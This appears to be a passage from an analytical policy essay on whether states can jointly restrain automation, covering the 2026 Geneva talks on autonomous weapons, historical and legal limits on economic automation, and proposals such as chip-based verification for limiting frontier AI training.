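| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
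| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia never accepted the word "negotiate", and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it will be legally binding.

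A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty accepted this because they feared leaving with nothing (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the result.

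About 100 states wanted a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Løvold gives higher figures of 130 countries that have signalled support at some time and 163 that voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. A vote for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to very little, so the conference count is the better guide to how many states would have started negotiating.

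### What the governments wanted

| Government | Position in November 2026 | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Voluntary guidelines | Humanitarian law already governs how armies fight |
| Russia | No treaty negotiations | Existing law is enough, and talks must also respect states' defence interests |
| Israel | No binding rules | In earlier rounds: existing law is enough, and autonomy could make attacks more precise |
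| China | Open to a new protocol | In earlier rounds: weapons that nobody can control or stop are unacceptable |
| Ukraine | Open to a new protocol | None reported |
| The seven proposing states | A binding protocol, drafted within a year | The laws of war were not written for automated targeting, and the weapons are already in use |

Resistance also came from countries other than the United States, Russia and Israel. Le Poidevin reported that in September India and Turkey supported the American preference for guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea and Japan also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a protocol.

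China's openness to a ban may do little to limit its weapons. In 2018 it told the expert group that a weapon belonged in the forbidden class only if it was lethal, needed no human at any stage of its task, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned to do things its makers had not expected. Adding an off switch would take a weapon out of that class. If China still holds to this definition, it could sign a ban and keep every autonomous weapon an army is likely to want.

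Ukraine's position is more surprising, because a country fighting for survival should feel more competitive pressure than any other. It may have expected a protocol to permit the drones it uses, or wanted to side with the European governments that arm it. It could also safely assume that Russia would block the proposal, so supporting it carried no risk.

### Why the major military powers refuse

None of the reasons in the table mentions a rival. Rivalry as an explanation came from journalists. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) said that Russia and the United States want "a freer hand" to develop such weapons, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) concluded that no country wants to come second. Both are plausible readings of what governments did, but no government stated either in Geneva.

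Elsewhere, American officials have been more open about rivals. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and soldiers. In 2021 a commission that advised Congress and the president on AI recommended against seeking a global ban, partly because it expected Russia and China not to keep their promises. The commission's reasoning is close to Vinge's. Its "someone else" is a rival that signs a ban and then breaks it.

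Washington seems to have been protecting its future freedom of action more than any weapon it had already fielded. 谭 notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several requirements similar to those that American diplomats helped delete in September, including a role for human judgement in checking the systems. A treaty repeating rules that the US armed forces already followed would have restricted them very little at first, but it would have stopped them from loosening those rules later. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, and in October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

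American and Russian diplomats worked together to remove limits on both countries. This is hard to reconcile with a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race. Perhaps each country values the weapons more than it fears them in the other's hands, in which case neither wants a ban and competition isn't what prevented one. Or each may assume that the other would cheat, so signing would mean disarming alone. A government worried about cheating would normally ask for inspections, but the United States asked for voluntary guidelines, which fits the first explanation somewhat better. Still, inspecting software may look so hopeless or dangerous that governments don't ask for it, as Vaynman and Volpe argued about military AI generally.

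#### The consensus rule

Under majority voting in November, the supporters would probably have won a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The consensus rule therefore explains why the conference ended as it did, but not why the major powers objected. A majority also couldn't have forced those powers to ratify the resulting treaty. States adopted the protocol on blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, when the leading armies were willing to give those weapons up.

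Russia could have allowed negotiations to begin and then vetoed the finished protocol. Blocking them at the start makes more sense if Russia feared that the other states would take a complete draft and sign it elsewhere. Because the veto came early, nobody learned which specific limits Russia or the United States would have accepted. The seven states' proposal referred to the elements that the experts had drafted in September but did not list any prohibitions itself.

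#### Definitions

The line between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary guided one is hard to draw. For example, a drone pilot might select a tank on a screen, and software might steer the drone for the last kilometre after enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The UN guidance does not cover this drone, because a human chose the target. It would cover a drone with the same camera, motor and explosive if the software were allowed to pick another vehicle when the first one drove under a bridge.

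A careless definition would also ban older systems that nearly everyone wants to keep, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. These difficulties took up years of the expert group's time, but they explain little about the outcome in November. States had agreed on a set of elements two months earlier, and the wording that Russia rejected was about whether to negotiate and whether to prohibit anything.

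### Autonomous functions in use

Fully autonomous attacks appear to be rare so far. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few instances, but not widely. NPR describes the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still controlling them remotely. In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish-made drone that could attack without a data link to its operator, but they didn't establish that it had killed anyone in that mode.

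Jamming is the clearest source of competitive pressure in Ukraine. Both armies block the radio signals that pilots use to steer drones, so a drone that can finish its attack without a signal is more useful. Each improvement in jamming makes more autonomy attractive, whatever either government thinks about the ethics. In October, Løvold referred to reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, so weapons there may already be starting to choose targets as well as steer themselves.

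Automation is also spreading through the work that comes before an attack. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. It also cites investigative media reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that rate, a hundred officers working in parallel would have six minutes for each decision, and ten would have 36 seconds. A treaty that required only human approval would permit all of these arrangements.

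This record shows that autonomy is useful in war and that armies adopt it in steps. No ban is in force, so the record can't show whether armies that obey one fall behind those that don't.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have meanwhile made two narrower commitments. In November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two years later, during the week of the Geneva conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on his return that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

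Bessent's own wording was narrower. He said that "SI", the administration's term, short for superintelligence, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). He added that the understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the Shenzhen talks but remained reluctant to accept a treaty.

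Countries give up little by agreeing to the nuclear statement, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, whatever their rivals do. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want retaliation to happen without them, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that purpose. A promise not to automate further could reassure a rival. However, neither country can check whether the other has kept it, because human control over a launch depends on procedures and software that are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

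The Shenzhen understanding covers more and is even vaguer. Nobody has said publicly what makes a military action "major". The opening of a war surely counts and one drone killing one soldier probably doesn't, so both countries might keep their word and still field thousands of autonomous drones. "Involved" could mean that a general chooses each target or that he approves a plan with ten thousand targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in its headline that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Neither has yet given up a weapon because of the fear they say they share. Until one of them describes a procedure that the other could check, the agreement is mainly evidence that two rivals can make such a statement.

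### A treaty without the main military powers

Some campaigners now want to leave the consensus process, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported such calls before the conference ended. The precedents are the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated on their own after talks under the same convention disappointed them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in the cluster munitions talks, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

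A treaty among willing states could contain a clear prohibition because it would not need Russia's consent. It might also influence countries that stayed out. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet it used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades. Multinational manufacturers and banks may prefer to avoid a weapon that half the world has outlawed. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminal groups and even individuals can buy or build some autonomous weapons. A treaty that controlled sales and exports in a hundred countries would make that harder, regardless of what the Pentagon did.

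The American example is weaker evidence of stigma's effect than it appears, though. The United States last used these mines on a large scale in 1991 and restricted their export in 1992, years before the treaty existed, and in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine. Stigma seems to have reinforced limits that hardly weakened the US armed forces, but it did not stop the United States from agreeing to supply the mines when an ally needed them.

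Autonomous weapons would strain a partial treaty more than mines did. Their military value is probably growing, and the countries most threatened by a neighbour would be the least likely to join or stay. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have just left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia, so they would be very unlikely to give up drones that can fly through Russian jamming. Without them and the main producers, a treaty might consist largely of countries with no plans to build the weapons. Vinge's warning about someone else getting the technology fits best here, since Russia, the United States and Israel would remain free to develop them.

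A country that joined a treaty requiring a human to approve each target could keep its drones and remove the requirement with a software update if it were invaded. For a hesitant government, joining would therefore be less risky than destroying a stock of mines that takes years to replace. But because the requirement would be so easy to remove, the country's membership would give its neighbours little lasting security. Such a treaty would do most good where members can enforce it on their own territory, by stopping companies from selling weapons that find and attack people without human approval.

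## Restrictions on economic automation

No treaty bans economic automation, and no government seems to have formally proposed one, apart from the proposals to limit the most capable AI systems. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, came nearest to a ban in June 2026, when its conference adopted binding rules for work that people get through apps. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists algorithmic management, in which software assigns and supervises work, among the subjects covered. Regulating how software manages people is far less restrictive than forbidding companies to replace them. Even so, according to Derechos Digitales (2026), one group in the talks tried to exclude algorithmic management, and some governments, including the United States, supported its arguments.

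The evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from places that restricted a machine or accepted a costly rule while their competitors did not, so it is better evidence about whether business moves to competitors than about the effects of a ban that binds everyone.

### How a restriction loses business

Suppose furniture makers in countries A and B build a table by hand for $100, and a machine can cut the cost to $80. A bans the machine and B adopts it. Prices equal costs and shipping is free. Before B automates, A's makers sell 1,000 tables a year at home and 500 abroad. For every dollar that A's tables cost more than B's, A's makers lose 2 percent of the sales for which the two compete.

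| Situation | Home sales lost | Export sales lost | Extra cost to A's buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free trade | 400 | 200 | $12,000 |
| Only half of home sales face imports | 200 | 200 | $16,000 |
| $20 charge on imports | 0 | 200 | $20,000 |
| $20 charge on imports and $20 rebate on exports | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Service that nobody trades, such as haircuts | 0 | None to lose | $20,000 |

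The last column compares what A's buyers pay with what they would pay if A allowed the machine. Any measure that protects the makers' sales also makes the ban more expensive for buyers, and the export rebate costs taxpayers another $10,000.

If the machine halves the number of workers needed for each table, A would lose half its jobs in the trade by allowing it, assuming sales stay the same. If A bans the machine under free trade, it loses 40 percent of them, so the ban saves only one job in ten. With the import charge, A loses just 13 percent under the ban.

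If B banned the machine too, A's makers would lose no sales, but buyers in both countries would pay $20 more for every table. The makers and their workers might want a treaty banning the machine even if most people in both countries would be worse off.

A border charge must also be based on something officials can measure. The European Union's carbon border charge, which covers imports from January 2026, depends on the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. A charge on automation would require officials to estimate how many people a foreign factory would have employed without its machines.

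### Ribbon looms, clean air and modified crops

In the seventeenth century, governments across a large part of Europe banned the ribbon loom, which let one worker weave several ribbons at once. Ribbon weavers had rioted against it. Karl Marx listed the bans in *Capital* (1867), including a 1685 edict by which the Holy Roman Emperor outlawed the loom throughout Germany. The Empire contained hundreds of largely self-governing territories, so this edict may be the closest historical case to an international ban on economic automation.

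The Swiss city of Basel lay outside the Empire. Emanuel Hoffmann, a merchant there, had brought a loom from the Netherlands in the late 1660s, and by the 1780s Basel's manufacturers had about 2,000 looms at work in the surrounding villages. Basel is a good example of displacement. There is less sign of stimulation, because its merchants had the loom before the edict. The German ban can't explain all of Basel's success, because the city also had refugees who knew the silk trade. Within the Empire, the Emperor renewed the edict in 1719, which suggests that many people were ignoring it, and Saxony openly allowed the loom in 1765.

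Environmental rules provide better data, because economists can compare industries that face strict rules with those that don't. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) compared American counties under strict air-quality rules with other counties. Over 15 years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the rest. Some of those jobs probably moved to other counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer.

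*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most. For the average industry, this effect equalled about 10 percent of the total growth in trade. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed later research and found that regulation had real but small effects on trade and the location of factories. Transport costs and closeness to customers usually mattered more.

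These results may not carry over to automation, because the pollution rules cost firms little. American manufacturers spent about $21 billion running pollution controls in 2005, less than half a percent of their sales. A ban on a machine that cuts costs by 20 percent would give firms a far stronger reason to relocate.

The European Union has allowed almost no cultivation of genetically modified crops since the late 1990s, apart from one insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain, despite the crops' economic benefits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that the crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers probably gave up less than those averages suggest. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade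 case against the Union's approval delays in 2006, but most European farmers still don't grow the crops.

The restriction moved some business abroad. The German chemical company BASF announced in 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science division to North Carolina. Europe also imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year, mostly from genetically modified plants, to feed its animals. It could keep the ban partly because it bought the banned crops from other countries and protected its farmers with subsidies and tariffs. Pressure to relax the rules has continued, and in December 2025 European negotiators agreed to ease them for some gene-edited plants.

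### Automation at the docks

American dockworkers have restricted automation through their contracts. The East and Gulf coast contract that expired in 2024 prohibited fully automated terminals, according to S&P Global (2023). The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, struck from 1 to 3 October 2024, and talks later stalled over semi-automated cranes. In February 2025, nearly 99 percent of voting members approved a six-year contract that raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, Fortune (2025) reported.

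The longshore contract bans full automation, which prevents terminals like one in Long Beach, California, where driverless trucks and cranes have replaced human operators. The union and employers must agree on any other new technology or go to arbitration, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. But three semi-automated terminals already operate on the East Coast, and employers have kept adding semi-automated equipment.

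The two sides disagree about how the machines affect jobs. USMX, the employers' alliance, argues in *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that one terminal nearly doubled its volume after installing modern cranes, and that hours worked rose equally. The union claimed that automation had eliminated about 600 jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach, but S&P Global gives employer headcounts there of 7,331 in 2019 and 7,550 in 2022. Both could be right if growing trade created other jobs.

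The ports may also have lost less by holding back on automation than the employers suggest. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* (2018) found that automation had reduced terminals' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but had lowered their productivity by 7 to 15 percent. Ports also cannot easily relocate. Shippers can send some containers through Canada or California, but the goods still have to reach customers in New York.

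European ports have continued to automate (Journal of Commerce, 2025). In November 2025, dock unions meeting in Lisbon responded by forming a worldwide alliance against port automation, whose members pledge joint action against companies that invest in machines over workers (International Longshoremen's Association, *Global Union Dockworkers Sign Historic "Lisbon Summit Resolution"*, 2025). The unions are trying to bind rival ports as a treaty would, but through private action. An operator with terminals in many countries would find it hard to escape such an alliance. But China's ports are among the most automated in the world, and the Communist Party controls the unions there.

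### The Tragedy of Productivity

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that labour markets and AI development suffer from the same coordination failure. It lists five conditions for what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors each choose between restraint and advantage; those who seek advantage harm the others; each actor does better by seeking advantage, whatever the others do; everyone would nevertheless prefer mutual restraint; and agreements are hard to enforce.

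In his model of labour markets, firms share a fixed total revenue in proportion to their output. Suppose ten equal firms share $1,000 and a new technology raises output per hour by 50%. Each firm can keep its output the same and cut hours by a third, or keep its hours the same and produce 50% more. Total pay doesn't change, and other costs that depend on hours are $20 per firm at the old hours. The table shows one firm's payoff before wages.

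| | The other nine restrain | The other nine expand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It restrains | $86.7 | $55.6 |
| It expands | $122.9 | $80.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Every firm expands and gets $80, although each would get $86.7 if none expanded, and their workers would have shorter hours for the same pay. If firms choose every year and always detect cheating, the threat that the others will expand again keeps each firm from expanding when the discount factor is at least 0.844, which corresponds to an interest rate of at most about 18 percent.

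Even in the model, firms don't always face this dilemma. When costs that depend on hours reach 80 percent of revenue, expansion by every firm is no longer the only equilibrium once the largest firm has about 27 percent of the market, because that firm would save more by holding back than it would lose in sales.

Dasdan's fourth condition, that everyone prefers mutual restraint, holds for firms and workers but not necessarily for buyers, whom he acknowledges leaving out. When all ten firms expand, buyers get 50% more goods for the same $1,000. If demand keeps revenue fixed, the extra goods are worth about $405 to buyers, while the firms together lose $67. Expansion is then better overall unless workers value their lost leisure at more than $338, about a third of the industry's revenue.

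The firms in the model adopt the new technology either way and choose only what to do with the time saved, so the model is also not about a ban on automation. The history of working hours is less gloomy than the word "tragedy" suggests. Annual hours in industrial countries fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to between about 1,350 and 1,900 by 2000, while those countries competed with one another. Dasdan replies that Europe's shorter hours need costly regulation and remain under pressure. He cites a Finnish study in which exposure to trade drove out plants that paid a large share of their income to workers.

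He argues that AI development has the same structure and gives it a severity score of 3,981, compared with 251 for productivity. The scores are judgements that combine his own ratings on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. The third condition, that seeking advantage is always the better choice, is also doubtful for the most dangerous AI. Unlike furniture makers buying better machines, its developers share a risk of catastrophe, which can turn the race into a trust dilemma.

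### Taxing robots when capital can move

Taxing automation discourages it without forbidding it. A Council of Europe background paper records a recommendation that member states consider such a tax to redistribute productivity gains. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that a tax can be worthwhile while workers who trained for routine jobs are still in the workforce, but that the best rate falls to zero once they have retired. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) estimates that the best rate is between 1 and 3.7 percent. Both results support modest taxes to help workers through a transition.

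When capital can move abroad, a tax on robots can fall on a country's workers and landowners instead of on investors. Suppose that investors can earn 8 percent a year anywhere, and that country A has 1,000 robots costing $100,000 each. The first robot earns 20 percent a year, and the return on each additional robot falls steadily to 8 percent for the last. If A taxes robots at 2 percent of their value a year, investors remove the 167 that earned less than 10 percent before tax. The remaining robots bring in $1.67 million in tax. Investors still earn 8 percent, while the income left for A's workers and landowners falls from $6 million to $4.17 million.

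The people of A have therefore paid the whole tax themselves, plus a net loss of about $170,000. This is the standard result for a small country that taxes mobile capital (Zodrow and Mieszkowski 1986). The tax can still serve a purpose, since workers whom the robots would have replaced may gain while others lose. If every country charged the same tax, investors could not avoid it by moving their capital, so they would bear more of it.

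Governments have tried this kind of cooperation in taxing company profits. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals, with rules that let members collect what another country leaves untaxed. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules, so even a well-designed tax agreement may not bind the largest economy.

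### Laws and rulings on replacing workers with AI

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to replace workers with AI. EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes a quality supervisor, Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month until his employer automated his work with AI models. He refused a job at 15,000 yuan, and the employer dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. An appeal court in Hangzhou ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was not the kind of "major change in the objective circumstances" that ends a contract. A Beijing arbitration panel had ruled similarly in a case published in December 2025, finding that the company had adopted AI voluntarily to stay competitive and could not pass the risk to its employee.

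Those decisions reject competitive pressure as an excuse, but a third could allow it. In a case reported in June 2026, a Guangzhou court upheld an award of about 35,000 yuan to a graphic designer. According to China National Radio, Judge Chen Shiyuan explained that courts must ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. Under that test, employers might find it easier to justify dismissals as competition intensifies.

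The rulings make replacing workers with AI more expensive but do not forbid it. The offer to Zhou equalled about twelve and a half months of his salary, so a company with cheap AI could recover that amount in little more than a year. Meanwhile, China is promoting AI throughout its economy (Fortune, 2026).

California has gone further for teachers, with a law of 30 June 2026 that requires staff in public schools to be "natural people". Legislators first dropped much broader limits on educational technology (Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026)). Another law, California Legislature's *SB 928* (2026), requires human instructors at the California State University but lets them use AI tools. Local News Matters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) reported that the university had rarely tried to replace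 its teachers and that no lawmaker had opposed the bill by June. Like haircuts, classroom teaching faces little foreign competition, so these laws are a weak test of whether a restriction can survive it.

California chose milder rules for private employers. Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that these employers must tell workers when AI causes mass layoffs and may not rely on AI to decide whom to fire. They can still replace a whole department with software if a human manager makes the decision.

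Brazil's 1988 constitution promises workers protection from automation, but Congress never passed a law to provide it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in October 2025 that this failure was unconstitutional and gave Congress 24 months to act. It also held that such protection cannot mean limiting technological progress (Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025)).

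Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these rules has changed how many workers employers replace. New York's experience shows why that will be difficult. In 2025 the state began asking employers who file layoff notices whether AI was a reason. Over nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices affecting almost 28,300 workers, and none named AI, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* Yet *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that American employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The two counts cover different employers, but the contrast suggests that some avoid naming AI on an official form, and foreign inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would probably learn even less than New York did.

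### Why losing a market differs from losing a war

A country that bans a machine can still import the goods it makes. In the example with free trade, B's automation saves A's buyers $8,000 a year even though A bans it. A country gets no such benefit from a rival's new missiles. So Vinge may be right that someone else will get the machine first, but the country that held back may lose much less than his warning implies.

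If a country bans automation in furniture making, foreign competition may bankrupt its furniture makers, but the country keeps its territory and government and can repeal the ban. A restriction is more dangerous if it slows the whole economy for long enough to weaken the country's defence. Limits on automating research could do this, because they might hold back many industries at once.

A ban on economic automation is harder to enforce than one on military automation. The United States alone has about six million firms with employees, and inspectors would have to find out whether a person or a program did the work in each of them. However, a few violations matter less. One hidden arsenal might decide a war, whereas a firm that secretly uses banned automation takes some customers from its competitors. Cheating becomes serious when the firms that cheat can grow quickly or when honest firms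 copy them to survive.

Restrictions on AI automation may be easier to enforce in one respect, because millions of firms can rent AI from a small number of suppliers. A government that could not inspect every office might still be able to control the companies that train the models and the data centres that run them.

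## Proposals to limit frontier AI, and how rivals have responded to restrictions so far

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, depends on specialised chips that only a few factories can make. The most detailed proposals for limiting it internationally therefore start with the chips, because inspectors can count them more easily than software that anyone can copy.

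### Two plans and a letter

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP).

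| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The draft would forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using the models they already had.

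The proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half speed would need about four years to complete a training run of the forbidden size. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so a small group could still train modest models without approval.

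Because better methods can make up for having fewer chips, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would help cheats avoid detection. Members would impose sanctions on countries that stayed out, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that both countries may audit. From the early 2030s they gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI is as able as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on safety until about 2040.

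Plan A would allow extensive economic automation. In its scenario, only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The planners recognise that growth on this scale could restart the rivalry. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

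"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case people need them. It does not set a limit. Its signatories include senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This description, by people who work under that pressure, is close to Vinge's view.

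The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and in September made his own call to slow down. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

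These companies have nevertheless kept building more capable models. Axios called their position a prisoner's dilemma, but they would behave the same way in a trust dilemma if none could check whether the others had stopped. The signatories' request for tools makes more sense in a trust dilemma, because a company that wanted to race whatever its rivals did would gain little from verifying that they had slowed down.

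### Counting chips and watching what they do

Inspectors would begin with the supply chain. Suppose factory and sales records show that a country has received a million advanced chips. It declares 970,000 in its data centres and shows inspectors another 10,000 that are broken. The inspectors can look for the remaining 20,000 through customer records, electricity use, satellite pictures, whistleblowers and surprise visits.

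New chips are easier to track than old ones because auditors can be stationed in the few factories that make them. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of the chips already sold.

The remaining 1.5 percent amounts to 15,000 chips for every million. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000, so a country with several million chips could hide enough for a serious training run. Plan A calculates that a secret programme of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

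Inspectors must also find out what the declared chips are doing, mainly whether they are training a model or running a finished one (inference). Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, whereas a few chips can usually answer a user's question, so a device that measures traffic between chips might tell the two apart without reading the data. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and later replace some of the inspectors' work with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. The monitoring equipment in Plan A doesn't exist yet and would probably take one or two years to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten.

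In a 2023 study of nuclear inspections, Baker was cautiously hopeful about checks of this kind. He concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. They would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could extend it quickly if they later wanted a stricter agreement.

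The comparison works because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a scarce ingredient that is very hard to make in secret. It works less well once someone has trained a dangerous model, because models, unlike uranium, can be copied. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could delete one copy in front of inspectors and hide another.

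### Why checking may get harder

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) lists developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett co-wrote the MIRI draft and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. His plan for restraint depends on preventing dangerous models from being built, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

Better training methods are the most measurable threat to a treaty like the MIRI draft. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If chip quality and training time stay the same, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only 16, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, after about eight years at the slower rate or about two at the faster one. Whether a treaty has time to work depends on where in this range the true rate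 falls.

Several small clusters might also train one model together over the internet. Governments could respond by lowering the limit below 16 chips, but then they would have to track many more owners. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. That would be stimulation in the strict sense, and it could begin during the negotiations.

Barnett considers some changes reversible, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors, and others almost impossible to reverse, such as progress in training methods or the release of a dangerous model. He therefore recommends modest preparations now. These make sense even for a government that doubts the danger, since tracking chips does not require it to stop anything.

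### Objections and the replies to them

Scher and colleagues answer the objection that a pause would hand the lead to China by pointing out that their proposed agreement would bind China too. If the United States paused alone, they expect that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also want nearly every other country to join, because a pact between only the United States and China would probably lose its effect within a couple of years, when a third country caught up.

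They concede that the United States would still give up its lead. In the example from Roussel and colleagues where the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning, an enforced tie would raise the laggard's chance from 12 to 50 percent. Astral Codex Ten gives the prospect of a tie as one reason China might accept Plan A. An American government would therefore accept only if it feared a catastrophe enough to give up a probable victory.

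*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win could provoke it. The paper contrasts China's stance with President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If this argument is right, a short American pause would be less dangerous than critics suppose. But China's restraint while it is behind is weak evidence of what it would do if it were close to taking the lead.

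IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and other inspection tools while extending the American lead. A longer lead would give Washington more time to respond to cheating. However, Beijing may see little difference between extending a lead as a precaution and trying to win.

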